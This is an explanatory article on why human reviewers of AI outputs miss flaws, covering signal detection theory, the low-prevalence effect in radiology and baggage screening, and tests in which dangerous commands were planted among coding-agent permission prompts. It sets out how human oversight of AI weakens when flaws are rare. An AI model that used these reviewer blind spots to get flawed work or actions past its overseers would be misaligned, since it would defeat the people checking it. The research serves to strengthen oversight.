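# How review conditions and fatigue limit human detection of flaws in AI outputs

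## What a reviewer of AI outputs does, and how missed flaws are measured

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The reviewer reads an answer, a piece of code, a label or a proposed action, and then accepts, rejects or corrects it. A flaw is anything in the output that the reviewer ought to catch, such as a false statement, a bug or an action nobody authorised. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving from decision-makers to reviewers of AI output. It warns that this shift depends on people reviewing well and consistently, which they do not always do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly says that adding a person to an automated decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes.

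A small experiment by Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gives a simple example of the task. Twenty-four people, most of them in professional jobs that involve regular analysis, each read 15 answers that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written to questions from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. One question asked whether a statement about free speech and democracy depends on a particular assumption about the past. Each answer was 42 to 150 words long and gave a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Participants only had to say whether each answer was correct, without having to solve the question themselves.

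Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a reader who followed the steps could notice that the conclusion did not fit. Participants rejected between 25% and 54% of the flawed answers, depending on the answer's length, and between 19% and 29% of the correct ones. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and they are imprecise. The 95% interval for short flawed answers is 13% to 42%, and each of the three length bands contains very few of the seven flawed answers.

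Review takes other forms at work. In code review, an engineer reads a finished change to a program and decides whether to merge it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions engineers at Adobe and Nuro who receive such changes from AI agents, at Nuro after the agents have worked overnight. Another form is checking the labels on data that AI systems learn from. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied a platform where crowd workers sort images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous and are scored on known-answer images mixed in with the rest. These workers produce labels rather than check a machine's, but they make the same kind of yes-or-no decision, item after item. The last common form is approving an agent's actions. In its manual mode, the coding agent Claude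 Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

### The four outcomes

In each of these tasks, an item is either flawed or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it, which gives four outcomes. Flagging a flawed item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The term "correct rejection" is confusing here because the reviewer accepts the output and rejects the suspicion that it is flawed.

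The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a flaw. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, it was 7 in 15, or 47%, far higher than a reviewer of a good AI system would normally see.

Counting these outcomes requires deciding what qualifies as a flaw. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the drafts removed the false details, and the least experienced one left them in, which makes five hits and one miss. If only fabrications count as flaws, prevalence was 2%. The audit also found six omissions, which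 would raise prevalence to as much as 14%. However, physicians writing the same notes by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so it is doubtful that most of the omissions were flaws.

Research papers also differ on which response they call a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which AI models do the overseeing, counts rejecting an error as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* would count that false alarm as a miss, so a reader who compares the two papers without checking their definitions will get the comparison backwards.

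### Why overall accuracy misleads

The obvious summary of a reviewer's work is the share of items judged correctly. It fails badly when flaws are rare. Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 10 of them are flawed, a prevalence of 1%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading is right about the 990 sound items and therefore 99% accurate, while missing every flaw. In general, with prevalence p,

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

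If 1% of items are flawed, catching every flaw adds only one percentage point to the total score. The rest depends on how the reviewer treats sound items.

Approval rates have a similar defect, since they don't show how carefully users reviewed what they approved. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be so, but the rate would also be 97% if 3% of the prompts were dangerous and users refused exactly those.

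### Discriminability and criterion

Hit and false alarm rates are better measures, but each still depends on both how well the reviewer can tell flawed items from sound ones and how ready the reviewer is to flag. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint signals against noise, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists industrial inspection and medical diagnosis among its later uses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI and must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

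The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspect it is. Flawed items seem more suspect on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some sound items look odd and some flawed ones read well. The reviewer sets a cutoff for suspicion and flags every item above it.

To turn this into numbers, let suspicion follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) for sound items and another of equal spread for flawed items. Measure everything in standard deviations, and put zero halfway between the two averages. The distance between the averages is d', the reviewer's discriminability. Sound items then have an average suspicion of −d'/2 and flawed items one of +d'/2. The position of the cutoff is c, the criterion. The hit rate is the part of the flawed distribution that lies above c, and the false alarm rate is the part of the sound distribution that lies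 above c:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Researchers observe H and F and want d' and c, so they run the formulas in reverse with z, the inverse of Φ, which converts a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. For instance, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Subtracting one equation from the other removes c, and adding them removes d':

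d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed items from sound ones. If a reviewer sees one flawed and one sound item side by side and must pick the flawed one, the model predicts success with probability Φ(d'/√2), which is 76% for a d' of 1 and 92% for a d' of 2. A c of 0 means that the reviewer favours neither response, and a positive c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging an item. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

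A reviewer with d' = 2 and c = 0 has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and a false alarm rate of Φ(−1), or 16%, and so misses 16% of flaws. If c rises to 1 while d' stays at 2, the hit rate falls to Φ(0), or 50%, and the false alarm rate to Φ(−2), or about 2%. The reviewer now misses about three times as many flaws because they have become stricter about flagging, although they can still tell flawed items from sound ones as well as before. The table applies these figures to the 1,000 items with 10 flaws and adds a reviewer with a lower d'.

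| Reviewer | Flaws missed, of 10 | Sound items wrongly flagged, of 990 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| d' = 2, c = 0 | 1.6 | 157 | 84% |
| d' = 2, c = 1 | 5 | 23 | 97% |
| d' = 1, c = 0.5 | 5 | 157 | 84% |

The reviewer who catches the most flaws is tied for the lowest accuracy in the table. The last two reviewers both miss half the flaws, so their miss rates alone don't distinguish them. The one with fewer false alarms could catch more flaws by flagging more readily, but would also raise more false alarms. The other already raises 157 false alarms and needs training, better tools or more time.

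In 1949 L. H. Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and could not explain it. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the disagreement arose partly because the radiologists used different criteria. The later advice was to go through all the images with a low criterion first, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

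The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for the experiment by Friedman and colleagues. For medium-length answers, a hit rate of 54% and a false alarm rate of 19% give a d' of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.4. For long answers, d' is about 0.3. For short answers, it is slightly below zero because participants rejected sound answers a little more often than flawed ones. With intervals this wide, the differences between lengths may be due to chance. The criterion is positive at all three lengths, so these reviewers leaned towards accepting answers even though almost half were flawed.

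d' cannot be calculated from a study that reports only one of the two rates. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a hit rate of 13.6%. Anthropic published the figure in support of replacing manual approval with an automated check, but does not report how often the same testers refused safe commands. If that rate was 3%, the overall refusal rate among ordinary users, then d' was about 0.8 and c about 1.5, which would suggest some ability to spot danger but a strong bias toward approval. If the testers also refused 13.6% of safe commands, d' was zero, meaning their refusals did not distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

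d' is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally spread. Researchers need graded confidence ratings to test these assumptions, because accept-or-reject data cannot test either one. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and the range of flaws in AI outputs, from obvious to nearly invisible, gives some reason to agree. Small samples can also cause a problem, because a reviewer who catches every flaw has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the counts of flawed and sound items, so seven catches out of seven become 7.5 out of 8, or 94%.

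### Three ways to miss a flaw

The two numbers measure how often a reviewer misses a flaw, but not how the miss happens. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody studied this in X-rays by tracking the eyes of clinicians searching for lung nodules. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes the resulting three types of error. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, they stay on it or return to it, but the clinician still reports nothing. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* puts the dividing line between recognition and decision errors at 600 milliseconds of gaze. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

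That split does not hold even for other medical images. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a type of colon scan in which there were hardly any search errors and most misses were failures of recognition. It also describes a study of lung CT scans with relatively few decision errors. The 600-millisecond cutoff also relies on an inference from gaze. A long look suggests that something seemed odd to the clinician, but does not show what they thought.

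In one striking example of recognition errors, experimenters inserted a picture of a gorilla into a stack of lung scans. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white nodules, and 20 of 24 failed to notice the gorilla, though their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

The three categories apply to AI outputs by analogy. An engineer may never open the file that contains the bug, may read the faulty line without seeing anything wrong, or may find it odd and approve the change anyway. Omissions fit the categories badly because there is no place in the text where the reviewer could look. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the clinician has to recognise that something is absent.

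The distinction also affects how to read d' and c. Suppose the reviewer with d' = 2 and c = 0 gets busy, reads a random half of the items as carefully as ever and approves the rest unread. The hit and false-alarm rates both halve, to 42% and 8%. All the additional misses come from the unread items, but the formulas now give a d' of 1.2 and a c of 0.8, as if the reviewer had become less able to detect flaws and more reluctant to flag them.

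Most of what researchers know about such misses comes from radiology and airport baggage screening, where targets appear in well under 1% of cases and a miss can be fatal. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) recount in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that medical imaging specialists first asked whether rarity itself changes performance, and psychologists concerned with baggage screening then tested this in controlled experiments. Their meta-analysis of 29 publications on visual search found a large rise in the criterion when targets were rare, but no reliable change in d'.

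## Why reviewers miss flaws that are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published an experiment in *Nature* on how the rarity of targets affects visual search. Volunteers searched crowded displays of objects, somewhat like the images on a baggage screener's monitor, and reported whether each display contained a target. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

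Psychologists call this rise in the miss rate the low-prevalence effect. Rarity doesn't make a target harder to see, and the volunteers could look for as long as they liked. Later experiments found similar miss rates. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or lower.

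Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner also noticed that people answered faster as the experiment went on. After a long run of correct "no target" responses, they gave up in less time than it usually takes to find a target.

### Screeners, radiologists and game players

Laboratory volunteers have little training and nothing at stake, so researchers later tested people who search for a living. In 2013, Wolfe and three colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags to inspect. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected a larger share of them in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, where the objects were scarce again.

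According to Caruso and colleagues, the fourth set was also the only one in which the experimenters told screeners after each bag whether they had been right. The improvement in that set could therefore come from frequent targets, feedback or both. The fifth set is more informative because targets were as rare as in the first three sets and screeners again got no feedback. They probably did better in the fifth set than in the first three because they had come to expect more targets, although practice may have helped.

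The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Over nine months, they added these under fictitious names to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an out-of-place case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

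The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false positive rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

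The two settings differed in more than prevalence. A radiologist who knows that a session is a test may look harder, and nothing in the laboratory competes for attention. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also say a cleaner comparison is impossible, because clinicians would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal scans. The rates from the two settings give a c of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, which means the radiologists were stricter about flagging in the clinic. But d' was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so they may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from normal tissue in the clinic, which rarity alone would not explain.

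Neither study tested frequencies far below 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) did, using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for banned items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 banned items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection rose with the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92).

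Rare and common items in the game are different objects, and players have had less practice with the rare ones, so the figures reflect both low expectations and unfamiliarity. They still show that the frequency of each kind of target matters, as well as the frequency of targets overall. Similarly, about 0.5% of mammography cases contain cancer, but fewer than 0.05% contain architectural distortion, one sign of it.

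### Two thresholds

The leading explanation, from Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), is that a searcher decides both whether each object is a target and when to stop looking. The searcher examines one object at a time and, if the evidence that it is a target exceeds a criterion, reports it and ends the search. If the time spent without finding a target reaches a quitting threshold, the searcher declares the display clear.

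When targets are rare, searchers raise their criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report one. They may then dismiss a doubtful shape as an umbrella handle when they would otherwise have called it a knife. In the terms used for X-rays in the previous section, this leads to recognition and decision errors. Searchers also lower their quitting threshold, so they stop sooner and leave more of the display unexamined, which leads to search errors.

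Wolfe and Van Wert tested a simpler explanation, that people speed up whichever response they give most often and make more mistakes as a result. They used simulated baggage in which 98% of bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as expected if the criterion had fallen, but the frequent "yes" responses did not get faster. They therefore treat the criterion and the speed of quitting as separate. Schneier (2010) reproduces their abstract in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

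In an eye-tracking experiment by Peltier and Becker with 10% prevalence, 76% of misses were search errors, meaning that the searcher never looked at the target. In the other 24%, searchers looked at the target but failed to report it. Kundel and colleagues found that only 30% of misses were search errors when the targets were lung nodules, so the balance between the two kinds of error seems to depend heavily on the task.

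### The criterion an ideal reviewer would use

A stricter criterion can be justified when flaws are rare, because reviewers should account for the greater chance that a suspicious item is sound and only looks odd. Signal detection theory gives the exact best criterion once someone has specified how bad each kind of error is.

Let a miss cost C_miss and a false alarm cost C_fa, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An item gives the reviewer a level of suspicion x. Passing it has an expected cost of P(flawed | x) × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of P(sound | x) × C_fa. Flagging is cheaper when

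P(flawed | x) / P(sound | x) > C_fa / C_miss

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the odds before looking, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often flawed items produce suspicion x than sound items do. Moving the prior odds to the right-hand side gives a simple rule: flag the item when the likelihood ratio exceeds β, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (C_fa / C_miss)

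For the two normal distributions of the previous section, centred on +d'/2 and −d'/2, the likelihood ratio is

exp[−(x − d'/2)² / 2] / exp[−(x + d'/2)² / 2] = exp(x × d')

because the squared terms cancel. The reviewer should therefore flag when x × d' is greater than ln β, which puts the ideal cutoff at

c = ln(β) / d'

Suppose the reviewer from the previous section, with a d' of 2, receives 1,000 items of which 10 are flawed. If both errors are equally bad, β is 99, its logarithm is 4.6 and the ideal c is 2.3. The hit rate is then Φ(1 − 2.3), or about 10%, so the reviewer misses nine of the 10 flaws and raises a false alarm about once in every 2,000 items. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 0.99 and the ideal c is almost 0, which gives the 84% hit rate and 157 false alarms calculated earlier.

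The table gives the hit rate of an ideal reviewer with a d' of 2 for other combinations.

| Prevalence | A miss costs the same as a false alarm | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 46% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% | 84% |
| 0.1% | under 1% | 10% | 44% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, review is hardly worth the effort at 1% prevalence, because the ideal reviewer makes about 9.5 errors per 1,000 items and someone who approves everything unread makes 10. Anyone who commissions review at this prevalence presumably thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and should want reviewers to use a criterion that reflects this.

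Discriminability also matters. The ideal criterion c is inversely proportional to d', so a reviewer with better evidence can act on suspicion even when flaws are rare. With equal costs and 1% prevalence, the ideal c for a reviewer with a d' of 1 is 4.6, and that reviewer would catch almost no flaws. With a d' of 4, the ideal c is about 1.1 and the hit rate is 80%.

Similar reasoning supports a somewhat lower quitting threshold when flaws are rare, at least for reviewers with other work to do. Another second of searching is worthwhile if the chance of finding a flaw in that second, multiplied by the harm from missing it, exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. That chance is roughly proportional to prevalence, so a second of searching is worth about a fiftieth as much at 1% prevalence as at 50%.

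### When the shift is a mistake

Evans and colleagues regard the low-prevalence effect as adaptive in most of life, since someone who thinks they see a flying saucer is probably wrong. In their view, the habit causes trouble in artificial tasks such as cancer screening, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A searcher who tries to be right as often as possible becomes reluctant to report rare targets, which would make sense if the two errors were equally bad.

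The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify the criterion someone actually used. For the radiologists in the clinic, c × d' is about 0.2, which gives a β of 1.2. At 1% prevalence, that criterion is ideal if a missed cancer is about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. If the radiologists were acting on the usual prevalence of 0.3%, the ratio is about 270. These are rough estimates from pooled data, but they suggest that the radiologists were already giving misses heavy weight while missing 30% of cancers. Whether 80 or 270 is too low depends on how much harm a late diagnosis and an unnecessary recall do, which can't be calculated from the theory.

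In the laboratory, the same calculation gives a ratio of less than 2. The radiologists may have cared less about misses when no patient was at risk, or people may adjust to prevalence much less than the formula implies. If the ratio had stayed at 80, an ideal reader in the laboratory would have flagged over 90% of the healthy cases, but none of the radiologists flagged anywhere near that many.

Changing the rewards alters how people search, but only up to a point. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) rewarded searchers for finding targets. Searchers found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. However, when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

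A criterion can also be wrong because it is out of date. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices to sort images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. Twelve of them first completed a block with feedback, which ended with a long stretch in which only 20% of cells were blasts. In a second block, without feedback, half the cells were blasts. Their criterion averaged 0.89 in the second block and was no lower in the last 60 trials than in the first 60. At 50% prevalence, a positive criterion makes sense only if false alarms are worse than misses. These participants had learned to be strict and, without feedback, could not tell that conditions had changed.

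### How strong the evidence is

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, published in July 2026, is the largest synthesis so far. It covers 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%). The average change in the criterion, c, was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, and the sign is negative because the researchers subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one. So c was higher at low prevalence, and the difference is very large by the usual standards of psychology. The change in d' was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), so a small loss of discriminability at low prevalence remains possible.

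The criterion rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more for each additional percentage point in the prevalence gap. It rose by almost one standard deviation more in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. Feedback summaries at the end of each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for such summaries came from one publication.

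Expertise did not reliably change the size of the shift, which suggests that professionals are not immune to it. Professionals and novices may still differ, however. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, medical professionals also became stricter when blast cells were rare, but less so than novices did.

There are signs of publication bias. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones (Egger's test, p = 0.013), as happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the more likely cause. They also point out that the range they predict for future studies, from −3.50 to −0.10, lies entirely below zero. But they calculated that range from the same published studies, which weakens the argument. After so many experiments, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but −1.80 may well overstate its size.

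Missing data are another weakness. The researchers identified about 140 eligible comparisons but could analyse fewer than half, because the original papers did not report enough data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions they included fell between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, the range found in airport and cancer screening.

### Were the misses only hasty key presses?

Fleck and Mitroff raised an early challenge. They suspected that people often see the rare target but press the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults search for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Targets appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays. Half the participants had an extra key that reversed their previous answer.

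| Targets missed | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Participants used the extra key almost entirely to fix misses, which means they noticed many of their mistakes within moments. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct their answers.

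Signal detection measures cannot distinguish a stricter criterion for reporting a target from a habit of pressing "absent". Among participants without the correction key, the average hit and false alarm rates give a sensitivity (d') of 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while the criterion (c) rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4 as targets become rarer. This pattern is consistent with a change of criterion, but a habit of pressing "absent" would also raise c, even if the person had recognised the target.

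The conclusion was too strong for the data. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections, and with ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to confirm a real increase. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then let searchers correct themselves in a simulated luggage task, and the searchers still missed many rare targets. Habit also doesn't easily explain the 98% experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert, because the frequent response did not get faster.

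Evidence is mixed on whether slowing people down helps. Wolfe and colleagues penalised fast answers with "speeding tickets", but misses stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may simply have waited before starting to search. Caruso and colleagues cite a different experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion.

Hasty responses probably explain a good part of the effect in quick, simple searches, where answers take less than three seconds. They are unlikely to explain missed cancers. Fleck and Mitroff themselves noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. A later reanalysis of that study found that the radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, as they would if the radiologists had shifted their criterion.

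### When rarity makes people flag more

Under some conditions, rarity has the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, participants saw neutral faces as threatening. Bownds (2018) notes in *Perceptual and judgement creep* that this happened even when the experimenters warned participants about it and paid them to resist.

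In one of the experiments, participants acted as members of an ethics board and reviewed written research proposals, as Gilbert explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers may have answer to why you're never satisfied* (2018). When unethical proposals became less common, participants started to reject innocuous ones. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, the response criterion (c) falls, whereas it rises in the low-prevalence effect.

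Feedback largely determines whether people show concept change or the low-prevalence effect. In Lyu and colleagues' explanation, people who keep answering "no" could conclude either that targets are rare or that they are overlooking them. Without feedback, they cannot tell which, and may start to accept weaker evidence for a "yes". With feedback, they learn that nearly all their "no" answers were right and become more confident in giving them. In experiments with the coloured dots, adding feedback turned concept change into the usual low-prevalence effect.

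Concept change is the less dependable of the two. In the blood cell study, novices who had begun with feedback did not change their criterion when blasts became rare in a block without feedback. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a weak reversal for images of skin lesions, but it was not statistically reliable. Of three face-matching studies without feedback, one found a shift towards flagging more, one found a small shift in the same direction, and one found no significant shift. Concept change seems to occur only when the standard is vague, such as "blue" or "unethical", and the person doesn't know how common the targets are.

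Professional searchers rarely receive feedback case by case. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of security professionals checking fake IDs, explains that if somebody already knew the right answer, nobody would need the screener. The mammography results suggest that the low-prevalence effect persists at work without such feedback, since those radiologists had none either. They did know that cancer is rare in screening, and Lyu and colleagues think this knowledge probably served as a substitute for feedback. In another experiment with blood cells, telling people the prevalence at the start of each block was enough to produce the effect.

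### Misses without early quitting

Two recent sets of experiments cast doubt on the quitting threshold as an explanation. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) had people look for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. Some saw still displays that stayed up for six seconds whatever they pressed. Others watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target, so they had no separate displays to quit and no "absent" key to press by habit. Across both tasks, people detected 48% of targets when targets appeared in 40% of the six-second periods, and 44% when they appeared in 10%. The drop was about the same for moving and still displays.

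In a second experiment, half the periods contained one of two target letters. One letter appeared in 40% of all periods and the other in 10%. People found 41% of the common letters and 37% of the rare ones. Because targets were common overall, a lack of them could not have encouraged anyone to give up early.

Becker and colleagues instead propose a filter that acts earlier in the search. Before attending to individual objects, the visual system rates everything in view by how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. People then examine only the objects whose ratings exceed an activation threshold. If rarity raises this threshold, people will examine fewer objects and finish sooner, so early quitting would result from the filter.

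The differences in these experiments are only four or five percentage points, much smaller than the one in 2005. Early quitting may therefore add further misses when people set their own pace, but the smaller differences could also reflect the narrower gap in prevalence and the lack of feedback. Participants took part online without eye tracking, so Becker and colleagues cannot rule out that some of them stopped watching for a while.

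Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, studied searches in which people must handle objects to see them. Participants rotated four or eight virtual cubes, looking for a T on one face among Ls on the others. A target was present in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. When there was no target, both groups revealed about 95% of the hidden faces, and there was strong evidence against any difference in time taken or rotation speed. The low-prevalence group still missed more targets, with odds of finding one less than half those of the other group.

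In both groups, the target had been visible on the screen in more than 90% of the misses. Dewis and colleagues attribute the effect of rarity to a stricter criterion, and suggest that handling the cubes left people with less attention for what was on them. They also expect people to be less thorough in a messier, more realistic search, where it is harder to keep track of what they have checked.

The experiment measured what people uncovered, not what they looked at. The researchers counted a face as revealed once it had been on screen for 250 milliseconds, but they did not track eye movements, so some participants may have turned a cube to the right side without ever looking at the T. Such misses would still be search errors, even though the participant had gone through every cube.

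## Does the evidence from images carry over to AI outputs?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the share of flawed answers from a language model and measured how many flaws people miss at each level. The case that reviewers of AI text and code miss more flaws when flaws are rare is therefore indirect, and depends on whether what causes this in image search also affects people when they read. It probably does, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

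### How reviewing text differs from searching a picture

A baggage screener looks for knives, guns and other objects from a known list. A reviewer of AI outputs often doesn't know in advance what a flaw will look like, since it may be an invented citation in one answer and a missing safety warning in the next. This should strengthen the effect of rarity, because each kind of flaw is much rarer than flaws in general. If 2% of answers are flawed and the flaws fall into 20 equally common kinds, each kind appears once in 1,000 answers. Players of the game Airport Scanner found only 27% of items about this rare.

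An open-ended definition could also weaken or even reverse the effect. When the standard is vague and nobody gives feedback, people sometimes flag more as targets become rarer, as they did when judging research proposals for the mock ethics board. Reviewers may do the same when they decide whether an answer is "misleading", but probably not when they check whether a program returns the right total.

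Text has an order to follow, whereas someone searching a picture must decide when to stop. Most people will read a 100-word answer to the last line, which should weaken the tendency to quit early. The order helps less with a long change to a program, which a reviewer can easily skim. Someone can also read every word without following the argument, which takes separate effort at each step. Similarly, the participants who rotated virtual cubes uncovered nearly every face and still missed more targets when targets were rare.

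Many flaws in text are not visible on the page. A false date looks just like a true one, so the reader has to look it up, and a reviewer of code may have to run it. Such a check can take minutes, while moving the eyes to another part of an X-ray takes a fraction of a second. The rarer the flaws, the less often a check finds one, so rarity should reduce checking more in text than in pictures. But once a reviewer has made the right check, the result is often clear. When a test fails, for example, a stricter criterion for reporting flaws is unlikely to change the reviewer's judgment. In text and code, rarity may therefore have more effect on whether people check than on how they judge what they find.

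Two further differences should have opposite effects on how many flaws reviewers miss. The habit of pressing the same key explains a good part of the misses in quick searches, but it should matter less in careful review, which takes minutes. Clicking through an agent's permission prompts is an exception. Language models also write flawed answers as fluently as sound ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart and so lowers d'. For an ideal reviewer who treats both errors as equally bad, a lower d' makes the criterion rise more steeply as flaws become rare.

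### How rarity affects the time spent checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a sensible worker would check an AI draft. In the model, a share p of drafts contain a flaw, which takes κ minutes to find on average. If the worker is equally likely to find it in any minute of looking, the chance that it remains unfound after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Repairing a flaw takes R minutes, and missing one leads to L minutes of lost time later.

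A worker who decides on the checking time in advance should add another minute as long as it saves more than a minute on average:

p × e^(−V/κ) × (L − R) / κ > 1

Solving for the point where the two sides are equal gives the best checking time and the resulting miss rate:

V = κ × ln[p × (L − R) / κ]

miss rate = e^(−V/κ) = κ / [p × (L − R)]

The miss rate is inversely proportional to prevalence, so it doubles whenever flaws become half as common, until it reaches 100% and checking stops. In Lijo's example, finding a flaw takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. The formulas then give these figures:

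| Drafts with a flaw | Minutes of checking per draft | Flaws missed | Missed flaws per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 5 |

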